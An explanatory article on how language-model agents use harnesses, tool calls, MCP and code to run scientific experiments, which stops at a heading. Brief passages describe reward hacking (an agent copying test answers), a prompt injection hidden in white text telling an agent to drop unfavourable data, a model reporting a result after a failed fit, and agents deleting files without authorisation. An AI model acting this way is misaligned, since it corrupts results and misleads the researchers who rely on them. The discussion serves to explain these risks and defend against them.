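# How language-model agents use tools, code and APIs to run scientific experiments

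## What a tool-using research agent is

A tool-using research agent is a computer system that carries out parts of a scientific investigation. It combines a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with ordinary software that acts on what the model writes. It can search a gene database, write a program to analyse a table of measurements, run the program, and use the error message to fix it if it crashes. In a laboratory with the right equipment it can also do physical tasks such as heating a flask, though laboratory work is still the exception. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery*, count both laboratory work and computer simulation as experiments, and found that agents worked mainly on simulation.

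### Why a model alone cannot run an experiment

A language model continues a text one token at a time. Tokens are the units of text it reads and writes. Each is about three quarters of an English word, though a long chemical name can take up a dozen tokens. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a random draw weighted by those probabilities picks the one to add to the text.

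Suppose a biochemist has a file of 200 readings on a lab computer and wants to know at which temperature an enzyme works fastest. A model can write a good paragraph about enzymes and a correct program for fitting a curve to the readings, but something has to run the program to produce the curve and find the optimum. If the model gives a figure of 52 degrees before the program has run, it has predicted that figure the same way it predicted the words in the paragraph, without using the readings.

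*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) points to two more properties that matter for research. The same question can lead to different answers on different occasions because of the random draw. The model's parameters also do not change while people use it, so it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Everything the model must consider about an experiment has to be in the text it receives, and that text has a maximum length, called the context window. A few million sensor readings will not fit, so researchers usually have a program compute the averages and give the model only those.

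The harness, an ordinary program around the model, closes the gap by carrying out the model's actions and feeding back the results. In the enzyme case, the harness runs the curve-fitting program on the lab computer and adds the fitted optimum to the model's text. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model. The agent is the model and harness together, running in a loop in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. In current usage, the model must make these choices for the system to count as an agent. If a programmer has fixed the steps in advance (load the file, fit the curve, have the model write a summary), Gunsilius and colleagues would call the system a workflow.

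Sources disagree about what a harness must contain. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, names four necessary parts and argues for each by describing what goes wrong without it. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model can neither observe nor change anything outside its text. Without context management, old outputs accumulate and crowd out useful information. The fourth part is control that does not depend on the model following instructions, and without it nobody can tell whether an agent that reports success has succeeded. Gunsilius and colleagues use the word in its looser, more common sense, for any program that executes the loop. But scientists should want de Macedo's fourth part. If a curve fit fails and the model reports an optimum anyway, a check in the harness on whether the program finished will catch the error, while an instruction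 to be honest may not prevent it.

### One turn of the loop

The harness first assembles a text containing the biochemist's question, standing instructions and a description of each available tool. A tool is a function outside the model that the harness runs when the model requests it. The only tool here executes Python code. Its description is a schema, a machine-readable statement of the tool's name, its arguments and their types. The Python tool's schema has one argument, the code, of type text. A schema for a heater would have a target temperature, of type number.

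The model receives all this and continues it. It first writes some reasoning, perhaps that the file's layout is unknown and worth checking. It then writes a tool call, a structured request that names the Python tool and supplies a few lines of code to print the top of the file. The harness detects the request, runs the code and appends the output, called the tool result. The result might show two columns, temperature and reaction rate, with 14 of the 200 rates missing.

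On the next turn, the model receives the entire history plus the new result, and writes code that drops the 14 gaps and fits a curve. If the fit crashes, the model receives the error message as the next tool result and writes a fix. The harness stops when the model writes an answer instead of a tool call.

Real harnesses add some routine checks. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after every tool result whether the accumulated text has passed a set length, and if so condenses it before calling the model again. The condensed version may well leave out that 14 readings are gone. Many harnesses also enforce a budget that ends a run after a given number of turns, hours or dollars, even if the model would have continued.

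The execution log is the full record of an agent's calls, code, outputs and messages. The biochemist can use it to check whether the agent dropped those readings before it saw the fitted curve or afterwards, when the curve looked wrong. The final report may not include this information.

### ReAct

An early statement of this pattern came from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, a name that contracts "reasoning" and "acting". At step $t$ the model has before it a context

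$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

the sequence of observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, and has to produce the next action. ReAct enlarged the set of possible actions $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is language itself. An action from $L$ is a "thought". It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it stays in the context, where later steps can draw on it.

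The researchers tested ReAct on tasks unrelated to laboratory work. In one set of tests, they gave PaLM-540B, a Google model, a few worked examples and three commands: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. They capped runs at seven steps for questions that needed facts from several pages and at five for fact-checking, because more steps did not help. On fact-checking, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for the same model reasoning without tools. On the multi-page questions, it did slightly worse, 27.4% against 29.4%.

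The errors are more informative than the scores. Yao and colleagues read 200 runs by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none of ReAct's. Nearly half of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including runs in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Agents that run code can get stuck in a similar way, rerunning the same broken script. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

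It is less clear whether the thoughts cause the improvement. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on simulated household tasks, OpenAI's GPT models did better when the prompt did not interleave reasoning with actions, and that weaker or even irrelevant guidance did no harm. These results seriously weaken the explanation that Yao and colleagues offered. They do not undermine the loop itself, because fetching a fact instead of inventing it helps wherever the reasoning is placed. The vocabulary also remains in use. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on industrial 3D printing, sets out an agent's steps as thought, action and observation.

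### The kinds of action an experiment needs

The simplest action is looking something up. An agent usually does this through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information offers one for its gene databases. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie et al., 2025) describes GeneGPT, an agent whose prompt contains documentation and worked examples for that API, so that the model can write genomics queries itself. But every service has its own commands, and connecting each agent to each service by hand is tedious. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data, addresses this problem. A lab that makes its freezer inventory available through MCP can open it to any agent that supports the standard.

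The next kind is computing, which means working something out from existing data. The enzyme curve is one example, and another is an economist's agent loading employment records to estimate the effect of a higher minimum wage.

A simulation or a training run goes further because it produces new data, such as how a protein moves in a modelled solvent or how well a new neural network sorts images. In computational work, a program called an evaluator often scores the result. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI in which the evaluator checks that a candidate program is correct, returns one number for ranking it against its rivals, and saves further measurements for later analysis. The agent sees that number and tries to raise it, so the quality of its work depends heavily on whether the evaluator measures the right thing.

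Finally, some actions operate physical equipment, such as a robot that dispenses 50 microlitres of buffer or a heater that brings a plate to 37 degrees. A driver, software that translates between a computer and a hardware device, turns a command from the model such as "set temperature to 37" into the signals that a particular make of heater accepts. Coscientist, a chemistry agent from 2023, covered most of this range of actions with four commands, which Ren and colleagues list as GOOGLE, DOCUMENTATION, PYTHON and EXPERIMENT.

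### Software experiments and physical ones

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes agents that plan and carry out computational research from self-driving laboratories, which choose, perform and analyse physical experiments within a set domain. The same loop can drive both, but mistakes have very different consequences in each.

A software experiment consumes computer time, while a physical experiment uses up reagents, samples and the time of whoever refills the robot. For software, the reading list *agentic scientist* gives $200 as the price of one run of Kosmos, a research agent from 2025 that reads about 1,500 papers and executes about 42,000 lines of analysis code per run. Large training runs cost far more, though the machines can be reused.

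Software experiments are also faster than physical ones, partly because an agent can try many things at once. The system of Lange and colleagues runs several workers in parallel, each with its own hypothesis and workspace. In a laboratory, a reaction that takes six hours still takes six hours however quickly the model writes. Automated laboratories gain time mostly by running around the clock. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes machines that do this for research on battery chemistry and cancer therapies, with graduate students fixing them when needed. The need to check code reduces software's speed advantage. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026), which draws on astronomy, reports that an agent can produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but a person may then need days or weeks to be convinced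 the code is right.

The largest difference is reversibility. Researchers can delete the output of a bad software run, restore a fresh copy of the files and restart the agent from the same point. Nobody can unmix a solution or get back a patient's last tissue sample. But software is reversible only if someone has set it up to be. Barnes warns that agents occasionally erase critical files without authorisation, and recommends running them where they cannot reach anything important. This is called a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep executed code from affecting anything outside it. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), for example, confined each agent to one folder containing a published study's data and code, and switched off web search, which also kept the agent from looking up the answers.

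A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's results are correct. Reward hacking and prompt injection can both occur inside a good sandbox. Reward hacking means getting a high score without accomplishing the intended task, as when an agent told to improve a tumour classifier finds the test answers in a neighbouring folder and copies them. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in outside material as an instruction from its user. For example, an agent might read a downloaded paper and follow an instruction, hidden there in white type, to leave out unfavourable data.

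### From chemistry agents to coding agents

Machines chose and ran their own experiments well before language models could help. The robot scientist Adam, which King and colleagues described in 2004 and 2009, used formal logic to choose hypotheses about yeast genes and laboratory robotics to test them, but it could do little else. Language models made such systems more general. In 2023, Coscientist planned and performed chemical reactions, and ChemCrow connected a model to specialist chemistry software. In 2024, The AI Scientist automated machine-learning research from the idea to the written paper. Each of these systems had a harness built for science. Meanwhile, programmers began using coding agents, which are general-purpose agents that read and write files and execute programs. Gunsilius and colleagues date the first of them to around 2023 and their wide use to early 2025, when Anthropic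 introduced Claude Code. Because coding agents can run any program, including statistics packages and simulators, much of the software built specifically for research agents became unnecessary. The Agentic Scientist, Sakana AI's 2026 successor to The AI Scientist, uses off-the-shelf coding agents for each stage of its research.

Scientists have adopted these agents quickly, though not everywhere. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and running more experiments than before. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 social scientists early in the year, found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. By October, 40% of the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?*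 (2026) used coding agents regularly, double the share in March. Both companies sell coding agents, and AI researchers and economists are not typical scientists. In November 2026, Barnes wrote that very few published studies had yet made agents part of their experiments.

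## How a model calls a tool

Tool calling, or function calling, turns a model's text into an action. This section follows one call to an invented tool, measure_absorbance(well, wavelength), which operates a plate reader. A plate reader shines light through the small wells of a plastic plate, often 96 of them, and measures how much light each sample absorbs. Microbiologists use absorbance at 600 nanometres to estimate how densely bacteria have grown, because a cloudier culture lets less light through.

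### One call from start to finish

The lab's programmer first writes a schema for the tool:

```json
{
  "name": "measure_absorbance",
  "description": "Measures how much light one well of the loaded 96-well plate absorbs. Returns a number without a unit. Does not shake the plate first.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "well": {"type": "string", "description": "Row A-H, then column 1-12, e.g. B7"},
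      "wavelength": {"type": "integer", "description": "In nanometres, 230 to 1000"}
    },
    "required": ["well", "wavelength"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It requires both arguments, and its last setting forbids any others.

The schema reaches the model as text in the context window. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template for its Claude models, which starts with a sentence telling the model that it has tools, followed by instructions for formatting a call, the schemas, and the developer's own instructions. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the fixed part takes 286 tokens on current models, and the schemas add to that. This text is the model's only source of information about this particular plate reader, so the description matters. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by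 far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences per tool.

Suppose the microbiologist types, "How dense is the culture in B7?" The model may write a short remark first. It then produces a marker that opens a call, the tool's name in several pieces, the two arguments and a closing marker. Anthropic's software finds the call by matching text patterns and passes it to the harness in this form:

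```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "measure_absorbance",
  "input": {"well": "B7", "wavelength": 600}
}
```

The harness now validates the call by checking that the tool exists, that both arguments are present, that the wavelength is an integer and that there are no extra arguments. This schema only requires the well to be a string, so a call for well Z99 would pass, and the function itself should check that the plate has such a well. The function then operates the reader and obtains, say, 0.42. The harness returns that number in a tool result with the same id as the call, so that each result can be matched to its call when the model has made several at once. The model can then write its answer.

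If the model leaves out the wavelength, the harness can return a result marked as an error, with text such as "Missing required 'wavelength' parameter". Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* reports that Claude usually retries two or three times with corrections before giving up.

A guessed argument is harder to catch than a missing one. Anthropic warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, Claude may fill in New York, and that its Sonnet models are more likely to guess than the larger Opus models, which more often ask. In the lab, a model might set the wavelength to 600 nanometres when measuring the absorbance of a protein solution, although proteins absorb mainly around 280. The call would be valid, but the reading would be close to zero, so the well would seem to contain almost no protein.

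### How models learn to call tools

In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta described an early method for teaching a model to call tools, which needed only a handful of human-written examples per tool. They started with GPT-J, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and a large collection of ordinary web text. They prompted the model to insert possible calls into the text, such as calls to a calculator or a Wikipedia search, and executed them all. Most of these calls were useless, so they had to be filtered out.

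The filter measures whether a call makes the following text easier to predict. For a call at position $i$ in a text $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the loss is

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\log p(x_j \mid z, x_{1:j-1}),$$

where $z$ is whatever the researchers put in front of the text. A low loss means that the model gave the actual words a high probability. The weights $w$ fall to zero after five tokens, so only the words right after the call count. $L_i^+$ is the loss when $z$ contains the call and its result. $L_i^-$ is the lower of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. The filter keeps the call only if

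$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \geq \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool.

One of their examples is a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The call divides 400 by 1,400 and returns 0.29. Suppose the model gives the token "29" a probability of 0.05 without the result and 0.8 with it, and the probabilities of the other tokens do not change. The first token has a weight of one third, so the loss falls by $\tfrac{1}{3}\ln(0.8/0.05)$, or about 0.92. The call is kept at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.0. Raising the threshold greatly reduced the training data, from 3,680 texts with calculator calls at 0.5 to 994 at 1.0 and 138 at 2.0.

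Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the texts with the surviving calls left in. When the trained model produced the symbol that comes before a result, the software paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let it continue. On three sets of incomplete factual statements, Toolformer beat the best comparison model of its own size by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points, and it also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The researchers allowed only one call per input to keep the model from calling tools endlessly. The filter is also poorly suited to experiments, because it keeps calls that help to predict existing text, and a new measurement, such as the absorbance of a culture that grew overnight, does not appear in any existing text.

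Developers now teach tool use largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each outcome determines how its parameters change. A task might provide a simulated plate reader and ask which of 12 wells holds the densest culture. The model tries several times, with a harness executing its calls, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Suppose three attempts out of eight are right and score 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.375. In a common version of the method, each attempt $k$ has an advantage $A_k$, its score minus the average, which is 0.625 for the right attempts and −0.375 for the wrong ones. Training then adjusts the parameters to increase

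$$\sum_k A_k \sum_{t \in M_k} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $M_k$ contains the tokens that the model itself wrote in attempt $k$. Tokens from successful attempts become more probable and tokens from failed ones less so. Tool results stay out of $M_k$, since the model is supposed to read measurements, not learn to write them.

This kind of training can teach long sequences of calls and recovery from errors, which Toolformer's filter could not. But the whole attempt gets a single score, so training also reinforces any careless calls in a successful attempt, and only many repetitions correct for this. Anthropic trains Claude on the exact schemas of some standard tools, including a command line and a text editor. The lab's plate reader will not have been among them, so the model has to rely on the plate reader's description and its general practice with tools.

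### Constrained decoding

Training makes valid calls likely, but a trained model can still write the wavelength as the string "600" when the function needs the number 600. Constrained decoding rules this out. Before each token, software works out the set $V_i$ of tokens that could still lead to a call that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

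$$q(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{t \in V_i} p(t \mid x_{<i})} & \text{if } x_i \in V_i,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the model's own probability and $q$ the one from which the software draws.

Suppose the model is about to write the wavelength, which the schema requires to be an integer. It assigns a probability of 0.50 to an opening quotation mark, 0.30 to the token 600, 0.15 to the token 450 and 0.05 to other tokens that the schema forbids. The software removes the quotation mark and the other forbidden tokens, then rescales the remaining probabilities to two thirds for 600 (0.30/0.45) and one third for 450. The wavelength will now be an integer, but if 600 is correct, one call in three will still use the wrong value. The model can also still choose the wrong tool, because the constraint only ensures that the tool's name is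 on the list.

Anthropic offers strict tool use as an option. When it is on, a booking tool that needs a number of passengers always receives a number such as 2, never text such as "2" or "two", according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*. The option supports only part of the schema language, so the harness or the function still needs to check some rules.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave 14 tasks to five small open models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and compared their outputs with and without constrained decoding. Without constraints, two models broke the schema on three tasks each, two broke it on one task each, and the largest never broke it. With constraints, every output fitted the schema. Some of the content also improved. Two models had written receipt prices as text, and when the constraint forced them to write numbers,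 the numbers were correct.

The constraints did not prevent other mistakes. One task required a web search and then an email, and the smallest model made only the search, with or without constraints. The schema allowed a single call, so the output was valid. A different model made both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." These models are much smaller than the ones researchers normally use as agents, and a large model would rarely send that email. But constraints have this limitation at any model size, because a schema cannot specify what the user wanted.

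Constraints can also make outputs worse, because the software checks only whether a token can still lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one from there. Özgü and colleagues give the example of a model that writes five binary digits, all equally likely, under a rule that permits only 00000 and strings starting with 1. Each of the 17 valid strings should come up one time in 17. But the first digit is 0 half the time, and the constraint then forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes up half the time. The researchers add a small trained correction that brings the output four to five times closer to the right distribution than plain masking does, by a standard measure, and takes at most 1.25 times as long. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up models by checking a draft of several tokens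 at once.

The effect of constraints varies widely between models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a benchmark of structured outputs, constraints raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered that of Hermes-4-405B, a large open model, from 92.5% to 35.0%. A lab that runs an open model should therefore test the model on the lab's own tools, with and without constraints.

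### A call through MCP

So far the plate reader's function has been part of the harness. If the reader's manufacturer supplies the function instead, the harness and the function need a common language, which MCP provides. The manufacturer runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools, and the harness contains an MCP client, which talks to it. The client first sends a request called tools/list and receives the schemas, which the harness puts in the model's context as before. When the model writes a call, the client turns it into a tools/call message:

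```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "measure_absorbance",
    "arguments": {"well": "B7", "wavelength": 600},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "lab-agent", "version": "1.0"},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

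The first line names JSON-RPC, an older standard for asking another program to run a function. The id pairs the request with its response. The model supplied only the tool's name and the arguments, and the client added everything else. The last part gives the protocol version, the client's name and the optional features the client supports (none here). Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the client to state the version and the features, and a server must reject a request without them.

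The response has the same id, a field marking the result as complete, and the text "0.42". The harness copies the text into the context and discards the rest. A server can also publish a schema for its results, so the client can check that an absorbance is a number before it reaches the model.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) divides errors into two kinds, based on whether the model is likely to be able to fix them. If the tool doesn't exist or the message is malformed, the server returns a protocol error, which the client may or may not show to the model. If the arguments are unacceptable or the instrument fails, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, which the client should pass on to the model. For example, a request for well Z99 would return a result marked as an error, and a message such as "No well Z99: rows run from A to H" would help the model correct its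 request.

### What changed in July 2026

Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software kits, so the revision of 28 July 2026 affects many tools. Before this revision, a client and server exchanged introductory messages to open a session, and the server issued a session number that every later message had to include. If a manufacturer ran several copies of its server to handle demand, a client had to keep returning to the copy that held its session, or all the copies had to share their session records.

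The revision removed sessions. Each request now includes the version and features, as in the message above, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a tool needs more input partway through a call, such as the user's confirmation, the server returns a request for it, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Support for long jobs has moved to an optional extension.

Many experiments still need a server to store information between calls. The revision relies on handles for this, identifiers that a tool returns and the model passes back as ordinary arguments. A load_plate tool might return "plate_9c41", which the model would then pass to measure_absorbance as a third argument, plate_id. Under the old design, the server could record which plate the session had loaded without giving the model an identifier. Now the identifier is in the model's context, so an agent can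 work with two plates at once, and the execution log records which plate each reading came from.

Model Context Protocol reports that giving the model a handle works better in practice than hidden sessions, though it gives no measurements. However, the model then has to copy the handle correctly, and a harness that condenses old text may delete it. The specification recommends that a server respond to an unknown or expired handle with an error that explains the problem, so that the model can create a new one. Starting again is easy with a shopping cart, the specification's own example, but may be harder when it means loading a second plate of living cells.

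### Large tool collections

Each tool's schema takes up space in the context window, which adds up when an agent has many tools. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* described a setup with five MCP servers and 58 tools. The tool definitions took up about 55,000 tokens before the user typed anything. Tools for GitHub, a code-sharing service, accounted for about 26,000 of those tokens. Anthropic had seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

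Anthropic's solution is on-demand tool search. The harness marks most tools as deferred and gives the model a search tool that takes about 500 tokens. To measure absorbance, for example, the model searches for "absorbance", and the full schemas of the three to five best matches enter the context. In Anthropic's example of a typical load with more than 50 tools, this cut the initial context from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Accuracy on Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections also rose, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for the later model suggests that newer models handle long tool lists better, though two models are weak evidence. Searching adds a step, and because it matches names and descriptions, it may not find a tool called "read_plate_v2" with the description "Executes read". Anthropic sees little benefit for collections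 of fewer than ten tools.

A schema can require the well to be a string without specifying whether the reader's software needs "B7" or "B07". The programmer can show the format by adding a few complete example calls to the tool's definition. A simple example adds about 20 to 50 tokens. In Anthropic's internal tests, examples raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90%.

Anthropic developed both techniques on models that are now a year old, but its current documentation still recommends them. It also advises developers to merge related tools, because a model is less likely to confuse tools when it has fewer to choose from.

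### Wrong tools, wrong arguments and recovery

According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". Measurements from 2026 suggest that arguments are the bigger problem. *Agent Seer* (2026) graded calls in test scenarios that an automated pipeline had written for seven MCP servers. The choice of tool was fully correct in 77% of cases, but the arguments were perfect in only 42%. The main fault was an inaccurate value in 223 cases, a wrong type in 31 and a wrong parameter name in 11. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) similarly found that most of the tool-calling models it tested consistently produced wrong values and wrong types. Schema validation can catch a wrong type, but it can't catch a wrong value that is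 still valid, such as well "B8" instead of "B7".

The format of the calls also affects accuracy. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models and counted a task as correct only if every required call was present with the right arguments. Two versions of GPT-5.6 each scored 10.6 points higher when they called the tools from code instead of in JSON. They therefore understood some of the tasks that they failed in JSON.

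An agent can make many bad calls and still finish its task if it recovers from them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. In 168 scenarios, they made one call in a task fail and varied the error message. The agents could use only the task's tools, with no command line or browser. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent then completed the step, averaged over the five models. Because the researchers caused the failures, these recovery rates do not show how often the models make such errors themselves.

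| What went wrong | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and the right tool to call | Cause and a step the agent cannot take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | 81 |
| Missing argument | 86 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Nonexistent item | 98 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Expired login | 61 | 82 | 84 | 45 |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 88 | 8 |

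The wording of the error message made almost no difference when the call itself was faulty, because the models could see the call in their context, but it mattered when the fault was elsewhere. After an expired login, a message that gave only the cause led to recovery in 82% of runs. Adding an instruction to run a terminal command, which the agents could not do, cut this to 45%, even though they had a login tool that would have solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the GPT-6 models tested, had the biggest drop, from 75% to 6%. It usually stopped and left the repair to the user. For rate limits, which cap how often a client may call a service, the uninformative "Operation failed." worked far better than an accurate explanation, because the agents often tried again after the uninformative message and nearly always stopped after the explanation.

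Harmful messages of this kind are common. Xu and Wu examined 3,001 error messages in 150 popular MCP servers and found that 949 included advice on what to do next. Of the 67 pieces of advice about login problems, 62 required a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page, because the developers wrote them for human programmers. The best remedy is for the server to name one of its own tools in the message. For example, a plate reader with an expired login should return something like "Call reader_login first." If a lab cannot change the manufacturer's server, it can have a small model delete the advice before the agent reads it. This brought the recovery rate after an expired login back to 82%.

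## Writing and running code as the way to act

A single tool call works well for a single reading. But suppose a chemist has put a different dye in each of a plate's 96 wells and wants to find the wavelength that each dye absorbs most strongly. The plate reader has a second tool, measure_spectrum(well, start, stop), which scans a well across a range of wavelengths and returns the absorbance every 2 nanometres. A scan from 400 to 700 nanometres gives 151 readings. Each pair of wavelength and absorbance takes about ten tokens, so the result of one scan takes roughly 1,500.

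### 96 calls or one script

If the model calls the tool once per well, 96 × 1,500 = 144,000 tokens of readings end up in its context window. Making the calls one after another costs far more, because the model receives the whole history again on every turn. The second turn includes one spectrum, the third includes two, and the last includes all 96. Over the whole run, the model processes

$$1{,}500 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 96) = 1{,}500 \times 4{,}656 \approx 7.0 \text{ million tokens.}$$

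Providers usually charge less for text that the model has already processed, but this is still an expensive way to find 96 maxima. It is also unreliable, because the model has to pick out each maximum by reading a list of numbers.

The alternative is for the model to write a program that does the looping and the comparing. Here the harness has made the tool available as a Python function:

```python
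import csv

with open("spectra.csv", "w", newline="") as file:
    writer = csv.writer(file)
    for row in "ABCDEFGH":
        line = [row]
        for column in range(1, 13):
            well = f"{row}{column}"
            spectrum = measure_spectrum(well, 400, 700)
            writer.writerows([well, nm, a] for nm, a in spectrum)
            peak_nm, peak_a = max(spectrum, key=lambda point: point[1])
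            line.append(str(peak_nm) if peak_a > 0.05 else "---")
        print(" ".join(line))
```

The script saves every reading to a file and prints a table of wavelengths, eight rows of twelve, laid out like the plate. The script and the table take about 200 tokens each, so together they use about 400 tokens instead of 144,000, or about 360 times fewer.

However, the model has to decide what matters before any data arrive. This script treats a well as empty and prints dashes if its highest reading is below 0.05. It would not detect that a dye has two peaks. A result of exactly 400 probably means that the true peak lies below the scanned range. The model can check such cases later only because the script kept the full spectra.

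### CodeAct

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, ran an early test of this idea, which they named CodeAct. They wrote 82 tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and science, most of which needed several calls to several tools. They had 17 models attempt the tasks with Python code, with JSON calls, and with calls in a fixed text format. Models had at most ten turns per task, and their answers had to match the correct ones exactly.

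The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with code. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The open models mostly failed in every format, and their best score was 15.9%, with JSON.

The advantage has two plausible explanations. Models have seen a great deal of code in training, so they may write it more accurately than JSON. Code also has loops and variables, so one action can apply a tool to many inputs and pass one tool's output to the next. Wang and colleagues separated these explanations with a second test, in which every task needed only one call. The same GPT-4 model scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with code on that test. At least for that model, the gain on the longer tasks must have come from the loops and variables.

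### Programmatic tool calling

Anthropic brought the idea to its commercial models in November 2025 as programmatic tool calling. The model writes a script that runs in a sandbox and pauses at each tool call, such as measure_spectrum, while the harness operates the instrument and returns the result to the script. Only the script's final output enters the model's context. On complex research tasks, average token use fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points on one test and 4.7 on another.

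Judging by more recent figures, the main benefit now seems to be lower cost. Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports 38% fewer billed input tokens on a benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On another benchmark, where each turn needed only one or two sequential calls, scores also stayed the same, but the cost rose by about 8%. Another drawback is that strict tool use does not work for calls made from a script, so the harness or the function has to check all the arguments.

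Scripts help most when there are many independent calls, as with the plate. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* gave Claude Sonnet 5 tasks that required a growing number of calls at once. When the model made the calls directly in JSON, it issued every required call on tasks with up to 70. Its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100, but stayed at 100% when it used a script. GPT-5.6 Sol managed all 100 calls directly, so not every model has this limit. The tools only echoed their arguments, so the test measured whether the models made the calls, not whether they used the results well. Below about 26 calls, scripts used more tokens than direct calls because their instructions were longer.

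An agent can also have a shell, the program that runs any command typed into a terminal window. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared direct tool calls, scripts limited to the same tools, and a shell with no special tools. The table gives average scores, in percent, on two benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents, which consists of work in banking, consulting and law.

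| Benchmark and model | Direct calls | Scripts limited to the same tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 52.9 | 69.4 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 45.1 | 67.1 |
| APEX-Agents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.1 | 40.1 | 48.5 |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 |

Scripts limited to the same tools raised the score in only one of the four cases, while the shell raised it in all four and used 19% to 72% fewer tokens than direct calls. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from access to everything on the computer, and little from being able to write a loop. The comparison may overstate the shell's advantage on TheAgentCompany, because Mak and colleagues had to build that benchmark's 60 tools themselves, and better tools might have narrowed the gap. Neither benchmark involves laboratory science, but much scientific computing suits a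 shell, such as converting files and running existing programs.

### The agent's workplace

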